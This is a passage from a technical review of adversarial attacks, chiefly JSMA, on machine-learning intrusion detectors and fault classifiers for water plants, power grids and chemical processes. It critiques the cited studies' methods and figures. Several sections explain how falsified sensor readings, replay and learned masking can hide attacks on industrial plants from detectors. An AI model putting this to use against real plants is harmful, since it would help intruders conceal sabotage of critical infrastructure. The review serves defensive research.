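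The scores did fall, so JSMA must have changed something. The researchers may have used different settings from the ones they describe. Or their version of the library may have checked the limit only after changing the first pair, so that a nominal budget of 10% let JSMA alter half of the features. Either way, these results don't support the usual argument for JSMA, that it needs to change only a small share of the inputs. An intruder who can falsify two of four readings already controls much of the detector's input.

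The paper is also unclear about which attack hides more intrusions. Moradpoor and colleagues report that, for malicious records, JSMA reduced the neural network's true-positive rate more than FGSM did, but FGSM increased the false-negative rate more. These two rates always add up to 1, so the two statements cannot both be true. The researchers may have mixed up the malicious and benign classes. In a poisoning test, they report that logistic regression missed all 11,993 attacks, but the test set contains 12,007 attack records and 11,993 benign ones. Their advice that an intruder would do better with FGSM depends on which class each rate describes.

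In a further experiment, the detectors also classified the type of attack. Logistic regression again did worse than the neural network under both attacks. But if the researchers named no target class, ART chose one of the three wrong classes at random. Only one of the three is "benign", so about two thirds of the altered attack records would have been aimed at another type of attack, and those that succeeded would still have set off an alarm.

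### Eleven days at a real plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a small but real plant that treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, ultraviolet light to remove chlorine, and reverse osmosis. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe running it continuously for eleven days and recording 51 sensors and actuators once a second. The plant ran normally for seven days. During the other four, they launched 36 attacks by intercepting messages to the controllers and replacing the values in them.

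One attack made a level sensor report 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. Because this reading was too high, the controller ran a pump to empty the tank, and the true level fell below the low mark. A longer attack could have drained the tank completely and damaged the pump. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator, as this one did. Most of the other ten targeted several at once.

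Sources differ on the number of attacks. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page by iTrust, the research centre that distributes the data, lists 41 over the same four days.

### Attacks as training data

Real attacks on industrial plants are rare, so a supervised detector has few examples to learn from. One remedy is to generate more. *Attack rules*, a 2021 paper that shares authors with the study by Mustafa and colleagues, derived attack patterns from SWaT data by looking for values that often occur together (*Attack rules* (2021) calls the technique association rule mining). Mustafa and colleagues used JSMA instead:

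1. They started with the 449,919 records from the four attack days, of which 396,019 were normal and 53,900 came from attacks.
2. They ran the CleverHans version of JSMA on these data, with a neural network as the model to fool, and obtained 112,480 altered records.
3. They added 410,400 records from the normal days, for a total of 522,880.
4. They trained a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on the combined data.
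5. They tested the three models on all 449,919 records from the attack days.

The paper omits two details needed to repeat the experiment. It gives no values for θ and γ, whose meanings it swaps, as Anthi and colleagues had done, and it does not explain how the researchers labelled the altered records. At least some of those records must have been labelled "attack", because the records from the normal days contain no attacks.

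### Behind the 95% accuracy

The headline result is that a model trained in this way detected attacks with 95% accuracy. Since 88% of the test records are normal, a detector that never raises an alarm would already score 88%. The confusion matrices give a fuller picture:

| Model | Attack records caught, of 53,900 | Miss rate | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, ever | 0 | 100% | 0 | 88.0% | 0 |
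| Random forest, every result | 0 | 100% | 0 | 88.0% | 0 |
| Decision tree, worst result | 46 | 99.9% | 84 | 88.0% | 0.002 |
| Decision tree, best result | 31,973 | 40.7% | 65 | 95.1% | 0.74 |
| Gradient boosting, worst result | 33,664 | 37.5% | 0 | 95.5% | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting, best result | 34,060 | 36.8% | 0 | 95.6% | 0.77 |

The random forest labelled every record "normal". Gradient boosting caught about 63% of the attack records and raised no false alarms, which would be valuable in a control room.

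This is hard to see in the paper's scores because they are calculated with "normal" as the positive class. The forest therefore has a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.94, although it detected no attacks. Gradient boosting's reported false-positive rate of 0.37 is the share of attacks it missed. Mustafa and colleagues warn that many false positives would make a detector impractical, but their models raised almost no false alarms. The paper defines a true positive first as a correctly detected attack and later as a record correctly classified as normal.

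Other comparisons of industrial detectors also depend on which score is used. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a test of methods for converting sensor readings into discrete labels. The most accurate method did not have the highest recall.

The decision tree detected between 46 and 31,973 attack records, and the paper does not explain what varied between the worst and best cases. The matrix for the average result is a copy of the one for the worst. However, the average false-positive rate is 0.80, so the tree detected about 20% of the attack records on average.

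Counting records also differs from counting attacks. Goh and colleagues report that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, so a long attack can contribute 3,600 records and a short one only a few hundred. Ten one-hour attacks would be enough to account for all the records that gradient boosting caught, so it could have missed the other 26 attacks completely. The paper does not list results by attack.

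### Training records made from the test set

Mustafa and colleagues write that they never used the attack data directly in training, and conclude that their method helps against previously unseen attacks. But they made the altered records from the same dataset they later used for testing.

The 112,480 altered records equal a quarter of the 449,919 attack-day records, rounded up, which is exactly how many rows scikit-learn sets aside when a user splits that dataset with the default settings. The researchers probably trained the neural network on the other three quarters and ran JSMA on this quarter. If so, about 88% of the altered records were originally normal. Even if the researchers split the data differently, some of the altered records must have been normal, unless JSMA altered the same attack records several times, because there are more than twice as many altered records as attack records.

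An altered record can be very close to the original. With 51 columns and γ = 0.1, CleverHans changes at most four columns, so at least 47 keep their original values from the test set. Some records may not have changed at all. If the researchers chose a fixed target class, CleverHans did not change any record that the neural network already placed in that class.

Removing the originals from the test set would still leave near-copies, as in the power-grid data, because a tank's level hardly changes within a second. If JSMA altered a random quarter of the records, each remaining record had a 94% chance of having at least one altered record among its ten nearest neighbours in time, five on each side. Even a three-minute attack has 180 records, so a random quarter would almost certainly include some from every attack.

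The neural network that guided JSMA was probably also trained on the test data. It needed labelled examples of both attacks and normal operation to tell them apart, and only the data from the attack days contain both.

So the experiment measures whether a model trained on altered versions of some records can recognise the originals and their neighbours. This should be much easier than detecting an unseen attack, which makes the forest's complete failure harder to explain.

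### How a forest could miss every attack

One possible explanation is that the models learned to recognise the alterations instead of the attacks. Silva Junior's results on adversarial training suggested something similar. Suppose that an attack falsifies a tank level, and that JSMA with θ = 1 then switches on a backup pump that rarely runs:

| Record | Tank level | Backup pump | Where the model meets it |
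|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.50 | 0 | Training and test |
| Attack, altered by JSMA | 0.95 | 1 | Training |
| Attack, as recorded | 0.95 | 0 | Test |

The rules "attack if the level is above 0.8" and "attack if the backup pump is on" each separate the training records perfectly, but only the first catches the recorded attack. Common decision tree implementations choose at random between equally good splits, so a tree could catch 46 records in one run and 31,973 in another. In a forest, the trees that rely on the pump could outvote the few that rely on the level.

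A smaller θ would not remove the clue. Of the 51 columns, 26 describe actuators such as pumps and valves, which mostly have a few states. A step of 0.1 would leave a pump at a value between off and on, which a tree can easily detect. The researchers could test this explanation by listing the columns on which their trees split and checking whether the models recognise altered records better than unaltered ones.

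Gradient boosting may have learned some rules that also fit the recorded attacks. But the study includes no model trained on the unaltered attack records, so it does not show that JSMA produced the 63%.

### An evasion claim without an evasion test

Mustafa and colleagues also list as a main contribution that their altered records significantly lowered an intrusion detection system's detection rate. None of their reported experiments tests this, because they trained every model in the results on altered records and tested it on unaltered ones, which is the reverse of an evasion test.

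Nor did either water study check whether the altered readings were physically possible, which some other attacks on SWaT detectors take into account.

### What a clean test would look like

A clean test of JSMA as a source of training data would split the SWaT data by attack rather than by record. For example, 24 of the 36 attacks could be used for training and 12 for testing, with the split rotated so that each attack is in the test set once. Attacks on the same sensor should be on the same side of the split, because they may look alike. Only the training attacks should be used to train the neural network, choose the JSMA settings and generate the altered records.

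This separation can change results drastically. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested industrial detectors on attacks withheld from training, and detection rates for some types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. It would be an important result if a JSMA-trained model clearly exceeded those rates on new attacks.

To show that JSMA deserved the credit, the researchers would need to compare several detectors on the same held-out attacks:

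| Examples added to the normal training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether attack examples help at all |
| The training attacks, unaltered | Whether altering them adds anything |
| The training attacks, altered at random by the same amount | Whether JSMA's choice of features matters |
| The training attacks, altered by JSMA | How well the proposed method works |

The detector without attack examples could be as simple as a range check, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves the range seen during normal operation. Such a check might be hard to outperform, because in most of the SWaT attacks that *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examined, the false value was far above the sensor's maximum in the training data. Wolsing (2026) found that lightweight detectors can work well in industrial systems, despite the field's preference for complex ones.

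The results should include the number of attacks detected and the time until the first alarm, as well as the miss and false-alarm rates. Each model would also need several runs with different random seeds, since the decision tree's results could vary widely from one run to the next.

Newer recordings from iTrust could provide a second test. A set from July 2019 has three hours of normal operation and an hour that includes six attacks. A set from December 2023 has 105 hours of normal operation and no attacks, so every alarm on it would be false. But the plant may have changed since 2015, and a model trained on the old data could raise alarms for that reason alone. Retraining the model on some of the newer normal records and testing it on the rest would help show whether the alarms come from changes in the plant or from the model itself.

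## Fault and disturbance classifiers

A fault classifier identifies what has gone wrong in a process, so it can make more kinds of mistakes than a detector that only raises an alarm, and an attacker can choose which mistake to cause. Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA for this kind of problem, with several classes and a chosen target. However, there is little evidence of how it performs on fault classifiers, and most of the reliable numbers are for other attacks.

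### Hidden, false and wrong faults

If an intruder makes a pumping station's fault classifier label a leak as normal operation, nobody looks for the leak. If the intruder makes it report a leak that does not exist, the operators shut down a healthy line. If the classifier labels a leak as a pump fault, the operators know that something is wrong, but they may switch to the standby pump, which keeps feeding the leak.

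*Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (Nicolas, Orozco and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two harms in a power grid. A false report of a line fault can trip a breaker and cut off customers. A hidden fault delays the response, which can damage equipment or let the failure spread. The third harm matters most where the diagnosis determines the remedy. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) reports that grid operators use event classification to choose remedial actions and plan maintenance. A wrong label can therefore lead them to take the wrong action.

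A hidden fault is usually the most dangerous of the three because nobody looks for it, but a wrong diagnosis can be worse if the remedy for the reported fault aggravates the real one.

Accuracy counts all misclassifications equally. A classifier with one normal state and 28 faults can confuse 29 × 28 = 812 ordered pairs of states. In 28 of these pairs a fault is classified as normal, in 28 normal operation is classified as a fault, and in 756 one fault is mistaken for another. If an attack picks a wrong label at random for a faulty record, 27 of the 28 possible labels are still faults, and in those cases the operators still know that something has failed.

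### When the steepest slope is the wrong choice

A small invented classifier for the pumping station shows how the choice of target changes the attack. It has three classes and computes each logit as a weighted sum of three rescaled readings. A leak is under way, and the logits are 2 for "leak", 1 for "pump fault" and 0 for "normal". The scores come from the saliency map for raising single features, with slopes taken from the logits:

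| Reading | Slope of "pump fault" | Slope of "leak" | Slope of "normal" | Score if the target is "pump fault" | Score if the target is "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 |
| Motor current | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

An intruder who wants "pump fault" might be tempted to raise the pressure, which has the largest slope for that class. But the same change raises the other two logits by a combined rate of 6, so the pressure scores zero and JSMA chooses the flow. A step of 0.3 shows why this is right:

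| Change | Logit of "leak" | Logit of "pump fault" | Probability of "pump fault" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 | leak |
| Pressure + 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.21 | leak |
| Flow + 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.57 | pump fault |

Raising the pressure increases the target's logit twice as fast as raising the flow does, but it makes the target less likely. If the attack used probabilities instead of logits, the pressure would fail for a simpler reason, because its slope for "pump fault" would be negative, at −0.10.

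To hide the leak, the intruder has to falsify the motor current instead, the only reading with a positive score for "normal". This takes three steps of 0.3 rather than one, and it can succeed only if the motor current starts in the lowest third of its range. A non-targeted attack would stop at "pump fault" and count as a success, although the intruder may have needed "normal".

With 29 classes, the saliency map may also exclude a useful reading because changing it raises the logits of unlikely faults. The weighted JSMA of Combey and colleagues reduces this problem.

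### Thirty-seven scenarios on the miniature grid

Nicolas and colleagues did run JSMA, along with FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest straight-line move across the nearest class boundary. They used the miniature-grid data from the 2020 study and trained neural networks on three versions of the labels. They also tested a second, simulated dataset on grid stability. These are the average accuracies, over ten trials for the miniature grid:

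| Labels | No attack | DeepFool | JSMA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or normal | 77% | 68.9% | 47.2% | 54.7% |
| Attack, natural event or no event | 78% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Every scenario separately | about 61% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Grid stability dataset | about 77% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 65.4% |

JSMA did the most damage with two classes and the least when each scenario was its own class. Nicolas and colleagues suggest that DeepFool's small changes are especially harmful when there are many boundaries to cross. That may be true, but they don't report JSMA's step size or feature budget, or FGSM's ε, so the ranking could reflect the settings instead.

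A larger uncertainty is what the accuracies measured. Part of the paper describes altered inputs that deceive a trained network, which would be evasion. But the listed procedure adds the altered samples to the dataset, trains new "poisoned" networks on them and then tests those networks. The accuracies are therefore not clear evidence of how well JSMA evades a working classifier.

The precision, recall and F1 scores for the miniature grid contain an error, probably mislabelled columns. Under JSMA with two classes, the table gives a precision of 47.2%, a recall of 49.3% and an F1 of 58.2%, but F1 cannot exceed both precision and recall if the researchers averaged all three in the same way. The scores become possible in every row if the columns headed "precision", "F1" and "recall" actually hold recall, precision and F1, which is the order the paper uses for the second dataset. This error does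 not affect the accuracies, but DeepFool and JSMA have the same accuracy with three classes, 59.778%, which may be a copying error.

Even in a clean evasion test with these labels, accuracy alone would not show whether an attack had been hidden. With 37 scenarios as classes (the paper also mentions 41, without explaining the difference), a wrong label chosen at random for an attack record would name another attack in 27 of 36 cases and an undisturbed grid in only one.

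The paper's literature review also overstates the evidence for JSMA. It describes a 2012 study of state estimation as using a JSMA attack, but Papernot and colleagues did not publish the method until three years later.

### Spikes in a voltage signal

In *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, Niazazari and Livani (2019) studied a classifier that identifies the cause of a sudden grid disturbance. They simulated 1,344 events on a standard nine-node test grid: 576 cases of switching on a line, 192 of switching on a capacitor bank and 576 short circuits. Recorders at three nodes measured the voltage every 50 microseconds for about 34 milliseconds, giving 680 values per node and 2,040 per event. The classifier, a small convolutional network, labelled 99.5% of the test events correctly.

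Niazazari and Livani used JSMA only for a visual comparison with FGSM. They plotted signals altered by each attack and judged that the JSMA changes were very noticeable and that operators or a bad-data detector could spot them. They do not give a success rate, step size or number of changed values for JSMA, and they do not report running a bad-data detector on either kind of signal.

Their judgement is plausible. A voltage waveform is smooth, so changing one sample by a large amount creates a spike that a simple filter could remove. A sparse change may therefore be easier to notice in a signal than in a table of unrelated readings.

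All the measured results are for FGSM, so they don't show how well JSMA would work. The attacker trained a surrogate on 150 events, and with ε = 0.07, 76% of the altered signals also fooled the target. Retraining with FGSM examples cut that rate to about 5%, even at ε = 0.3. The study calls the attack black-box, but the smart-grid review points out that the attacker still has to know the meaning and structure of the input signals.

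The 76% figure also combines errors of very different importance. This classifier has no "normal" class, but two of its three event classes are routine switching. Labelling a short circuit as switching hides a fault, and labelling switching as a short circuit reports a fault that did not happen. Confusing the two kinds of switching would usually do much less harm. Niazazari and Livani aimed for any wrong label and do not break down the results by type of error.

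One of their FGSM experiments suggests that, for time series, JSMA's budget should limit the number of devices altered instead of the number of values. They let the attacker alter one, two or all three recorders, and the attack worked far better with all three. An intruder who controls a recorder can change all 680 of its values as easily as one. Because JSMA counts values, three changes spread across three recorders would count as a smaller attack than 680 changes at one, although the first requires three break-ins.

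### False data in state estimation

Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so a program estimates the voltages across the grid from many overlapping measurements. It also checks whether the measurements agree. Suppose three meters should read x, x and 2x, and the true value of x is 1. An intruder who changes the readings from 1, 1 and 2 to 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2 shifts the estimate by 10%, but the readings still agree, so they pass the check. Researchers therefore train classifiers to detect such false data.

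Sayghe, Zhao and Konstantinou (2020), in *Evasion Attacks with Adversarial Deep Learning Against Power System State Estimation*, attacked one of these detectors. They simulated a standard grid with 14 nodes and 54 measurements, using demand recorded in New York State in 2018. The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an accuracy of almost 99%. It has only two classes, so JSMA does no more than rank the features by their slopes. Sayghe and colleagues used the non-targeted version and varied δ, the amount added to each selected feature:

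| δ | Accuracy | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79.8% | 16.7% | 89.3% |
| 0.2 | 87.7% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 50.1% | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| 0.02 | 66.3% | 20.5% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 10.8% | 59.7% | 55.8% |

Sayghe and colleagues conclude that smaller changes do more damage. The table supports this only loosely, since accuracy was lower at δ = 0.03 than at 0.02 and lower at 0.3 than at 0.2. The result is also strange for an attacker who has the network's gradients. On images of digits, JSMA kept changing pixels and reached its target in 97% of attempts, but here the detector still caught 80% of the false data at δ = 0.2. They may have limited the number of changes, but they don't report a limit.

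The most dramatic result, an accuracy of 10.8% at δ = 0.01, cannot be right. The detector caught about 40 of every 100 false-data samples and missed 60. Its precision of 55.8% means that it also raised about 32 false alarms, so the test set must have held at least 32 normal samples for every 100 false ones. That makes 92 errors in at least 132 samples, or an accuracy of at least 31%. The first two rows are also inconsistent with each other, because they imply that false data made up 76% and 62% of the samples, and this share should not change if the test set stayed the same.

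Sayghe and colleagues also write that non-targeted JSMA increases the network's confidence in the true label, but the version they cite, by Wiyatno and Xu, lowers it. Since the scores fell, the mistake is probably only in the text. The safest reading is that JSMA substantially weakened this detector, though the table does not establish by how much.

They also do not report whether the altered measurements would still pass the agreement check. In the three-meter example, raising only the first reading from 1.1 to 1.3 could cause a misclassification but would make the meters disagree.

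Moradpoor and colleagues summarise another comparison, which tested JSMA and three other attacks on classification, forecasting and control models for power systems. The models were vulnerable, and generative adversarial networks gave the best defence, but the summary includes no separate figures for JSMA.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

None of these JSMA experiments involves a chemical plant, a bearing or a wind turbine. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of attacks on fault diagnosis in chemical plants, but it does not include JSMA. Its experiments use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to test fault classifiers. This version has 52 sensors and 28 types of fault, with 100 runs of each. The classifier's input is the last 32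 readings from every sensor, or 1,664 values at a time.

The tests covered three neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the whole window of readings as one long row; a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), which processes the readings in order; and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the readings. Without an attack, their accuracies were 89%, 91% and 90%, respectively.

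The six attacks were random noise, FGSM, FGSM through a surrogate, projected gradient descent (PGD, which repeats FGSM in small steps), DeepFool, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. All of them could change every value, by at most ε standard deviations. At the largest setting, ε = 0.3, the accuracies were:

| Attack | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 40% | 42% |
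| FGSM | 46% | 30% | 31% |
| FGSM through a surrogate | 31% | 28% | 33% |
| PGD | 46% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24% | 22% | 19% |

The MLP kept the most accuracy on average across the attacks and the GRU kept the least, although the GRU had been the most accurate before the attacks. No attack was the strongest on every network. The MLP's results for DeepFool and for the Carlini and Wagner attack are identical at every ε, so one row may be a copy of the other.

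At ε = 0.03, noise left the MLP at 88% while FGSM cut it to 54%, so the direction of the changes clearly mattered. At ε = 0.3, noise did almost as much damage as FGSM. A random baseline therefore matters in JSMA studies too, and the 2020 power-grid study lacks one.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues then compared defences. The table shows the TCN's accuracy without an attack and at ε = 0.3:

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Worst of all six attacks |
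|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 31% | 29% | 19% | 19% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 77% | 74% | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 60% | 66% | 64% | 53% |
| FGSM training plus rounding to 256 levels | 89% | 75% | 42% | 76% | 42% |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 82% | 29% | 30% | 71% | 29% |
| Defensive distillation | not given | 87% | 81% | 23% | 23% |
| Gradient regularisation | not given | 20% | 19% | 5% | 5% |

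An autoencoder here is a network that tries to reconstruct the original readings from altered ones. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes during training. The last column matters most against an attacker who can choose the method. Adversarial training with PGD does best there, but it scores 13 points lower when there is no attack. The researchers' own combination of FGSM training and rounding loses only one point without an attack but fails against PGD. Distillation scores very well against FGSM and PGD, but FGSM through a surrogate cut the TCN to 26%. This fits Carlini and Wagner's earlier finding that distillation hides a network's slopes without removing its adversarial examples.

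This ranking may not hold for JSMA, which changes a few values by a lot. If a sensor's readings span six standard deviations, rounding them to 32 levels makes each level about 0.19 standard deviations wide, which can erase many small changes. A JSMA step of a tenth of the range is 0.6 standard deviations, enough to cross three levels. Training on PGD examples with shifts of up to 0.3 does not prepare a network for a step that large either.

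Pozdnyakov and colleagues also counted any wrong diagnosis as a successful attack, so their results do not show how often the classifier missed a fault, reported one that was not there or mistook one fault for another.

*AADMIP* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's testing tool, which includes a bearing dataset but not JSMA. Limiting the number of changed values would mean little for the bearing data, because they come from a single vibration sensor and an intruder who controls it controls the classifier's entire input.

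*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) is the closest work to a test of JSMA on a chemical plant. Its attack can change only one variable, and it uses a Jacobian to guide the choice so that the altered samples do not stand out when an engineer plots the data in fewer dimensions. The attack's success rate was close to that of the strongest gradient attack tested, which changes every variable, on the Tennessee Eastman data, and higher on a dataset of steel-plate defects. This is good evidence that sparse attacks can work on fault classifiers, but the algorithm differs from JSMA and uses the Jacobian for a different purpose, so its success rate cannot be used as an estimate of JSMA's.

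A direct test would run JSMA on the Tennessee Eastman data for each of the 812 pairs of true and target states, with a limit on the number of sensors changed. It would show which faults an intruder could hide by falsifying two or three sensors, and which the intruder could only disguise as another fault.

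## Attacks that must respect the physics of the plant

JSMA changes each column as if the others could stay the same. In a plant, the columns describe one connected process, so most combinations of values never occur. Whether an altered row could come from a working plant depends on what the devices can report, the physics that links them, and where in the network the intruder can interfere.

### What a plant allows

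Valves and pumps report only a few states. If JSMA moves a closed valve's reading a tenth of the way to open, the record contains a value that no valve can report. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) point out in *VAASI* that a simple rule could reject such a record before it reached the detector.

A tank's level has to agree with the flow through its pipes:

floor area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

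Suppose a tank has a floor of 2 square metres and a closed outlet, and 4 litres flow in every second. The level then rises by 2 millimetres a second. If the level sensor has a range of 1 metre, a JSMA step of 0.1 adds 100 millimetres to a reading:

| What the intruder falsifies | Reported change in level per second | Net inflow this would require | Reported inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 mm | 4 l/s | 4 l/s |
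| One level reading, by one step | +102 mm, then −98 mm | 204 l/s, then −196 l/s | 4 l/s |
| Every level reading, by a slowly growing amount | +3 mm | 6 l/s | 4 l/s |
| Every level and inflow reading | +3 mm | 6 l/s | 6 l/s |

The single step also makes the readings jump from one row to the next. A detector that checks one row at a time misses this, but anyone who compares neighbouring rows can see it. If the intruder falsifies the level gradually, the jump disappears, but 2 litres a second remain unexplained. To remove both signs, the intruder has to falsify two sensors for as long as the attack lasts. JSMA tries to change as few features as possible, so it tends to make readings inconsistent with each other, and restoring the consistency means falsifying more sensors.

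A false reading can also change the process itself. If the raised level reading reaches the controller, the controller closes the inlet valve, the real inflow stops, and every later row of data differs from the one the intruder planned for. Experiments on stored tables miss this effect because the recorded values don't change in response to the attack.

The problem disappears if the detector and the controller read different copies of the data. An intruder can then hide an attack by altering only the detector's copy, without disturbing the control loop. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes earlier work on water distribution in which the attacker went further, sending one false value to the controller and another to the detector. Evasion is much harder when both read the same data. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks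 on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a study that found no effective attack in that case, even though the attacker knew the detector fully and the plant's future states perfectly.

### Concealment with some of the sensors

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tests how much an intruder can hide while controlling only part of the data. The detector is an autoencoder trained to reproduce normal readings. It raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the readings and its reproduction exceeds a threshold. The intruder alters readings on their way from the controllers to the supervisory system, so the detector receives false data, but the alterations do not affect the physical process.

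The study compared three ways of hiding an attack from the detector. A replay attack sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. The white-box method finds the sensor whose reading the detector reproduces worst, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats this until the error falls below the detection threshold. The black-box method needs no access to the detector. The intruder trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, rounding pump states to whole numbers.

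The data came from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors in the part they used. These are the miss rates, counted over the records from attacks:

| Data and access | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all sensors | 40% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| BATADAL, one controller's sensors | 40% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
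| WADI, all sensors | 32% | 93% | 93% | 69% |
| WADI, one controller's sensors | 32% | 36% | 88% | 64% |

On WADI, an intruder with full knowledge of the detector could hide almost as much by controlling one controller as by controlling the whole plant. Altering four of the 82 sensors was enough for a miss rate of 88%. For a black-box intruder who controlled one controller, the miss rate was 64% if the intruder could read every sensor in the plant and 55% if not.

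Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the intruder controls at least 95% of the features, because the replayed readings no longer fit the real ones. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) repeats this as a general finding, but the evidence for it is one series of BATADAL tests, in which replay began to work at 40 of 43 sensors. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors reduced detection. Even on BATADAL, replaying one controller's sensors raised the miss rate from 40% to 64%.

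The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five process manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. The black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds per record, which is fast enough for a running plant. However, the intruder in the live test could alter every sensor, so the test gives little evidence about an intruder who controls only a few.

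Neither method follows JSMA's procedure. Like JSMA, the white-box search changes features one after another, but it chooses them by their current error rather than by a gradient, and it can move a reading anywhere in its normal range in a single step. The tests measured only whether the detector raised an alarm. A separate check of the readings against the tank equation might have caught some of the false ones.

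### A detector that remembers the last 100 seconds

Zizzo and colleagues attacked a detector that predicts the next state of the SWaT water plant from the previous 100 seconds of data. The detector adds up each sensor's prediction errors over ten seconds and raises an alarm if any sensor's total is too high.

Such a detector is hard to fool because each false reading also feeds into the next prediction. Suppose it predicts that a level will rise by 2 millimetres each second, and the readings are 798, 800 and 850. The last reading is 48 millimetres too high. Changing the middle reading to 848 makes the last one fit, but moves the 48-millimetre error to the middle one. JSMA does not have this complication because its target class is fixed.

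The intruder in this study knows everything about the detector and controls the readings that certain sensors send to it, but not the readings that the controllers receive. One method feeds the detector its own predictions as if they were readings, which requires no knowledge of the plant. The other adjusts the whole sequence of false readings together so that no sensor sets off an alarm at any point. The intruder then needs a forecast of the plant's behavior during the attack that is correct except for random sensor noise.

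Both methods start with the sensor that contributes most to the alarm and add others until the alarm stops. The researchers then remove any sensor that has become unnecessary, which JSMA never does.

| | 12 flow and level sensors | 26 sensors, pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected before concealment, of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, attacks hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Features falsified on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
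| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 | 15 |

Zizzo and colleagues counted an attack as hidden only if it caused no alarm from start to finish, which is a stricter test than a lower detection rate. In the tests with 12 sensors, hiding attacks that had set off alarms on fewer than six sensors required falsifying 1.4 sensors on average, and hiding the others required 5.63. In one attack on a tank, falsifying a single level sensor stopped alarms on four sensors, because the detector used that level to predict the other three. Replay needed 10.26 features on average in the mixed data.

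This is the best evidence that a sparse attack can work against an industrial detector, but it assumes the attacker has a lot of access. The last row of the table shows how much the attack's success depends on knowing the exact model. The retrained detector, which had the same design and training data, caught 12 of the 27 attacks that the original had missed in the mixed data.

### Keeping the attack an attack

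Perales Gómez and colleagues also require that the altered record still describe an attack, a condition most studies ignore. If an intruder's false command to open a valve becomes a command to leave it closed, the detector raises no alarm, but the command no longer affects the plant either. They criticise the JSMA study by Anthi and colleagues for checking neither this condition nor whether discrete values remained valid.

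The requirement makes sense only if the altered record also reaches the equipment. An intruder who alters a separate copy would ideally make the record look completely normal, which is why replaying earlier readings from every sensor works so well.

Their attack, VAASIS, targets a neural network that classifies five-second windows of WADI data with 96 features. The intruder has the trained network and knows its features. VAASIS works in four steps:

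1. It uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision, to select roughly the top tenth of the features.
2. It changes the selected continuous features with PGD.
3. It copies the selected discrete features from the most similar normal record.
4. It asks a random forest whether the result is still abnormal and, if not, shifts more features until the forest says it is.

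Like JSMA, VAASIS changes a limited set of features chosen separately for each record. But SHAP estimates the effect of replacing a feature's value with values from other records, whereas the slopes JSMA uses describe only the effect of a tiny change.

In the setting where each attack limited the largest change to any value, the results were:

| Attack | Attack records labelled normal | Mean error |
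|---|---|---|
| PGD on all features | 92% | 17.574 |
| VAASIS | 85.5% | 0.205 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23.3% | 0.027 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues consider VAASIS the best compromise, but the comparison is uneven. VAASIS could change a value by up to four standard deviations and PGD by at most one, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for only ten rounds because it requires so much computation.

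The validity check is also weaker than its name suggests, because the random forest tests only whether the record resembles past attacks, not whether the process could produce it. If VAASIS copies "valve closed" from a normal record but leaves the flow reading unchanged, the two can contradict each other. In the paper's worked example, the only feature treated as categorical is a modulating valve, although the paper's list of sensors describes it as continuous.

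### The sensors the intruder holds

These experiments support the best argument for JSMA in a plant. An intruder who has broken into two or three devices cannot use FGSM, which needs control of every column. A sparse attack at least tests what such an intruder could achieve with a few false readings.

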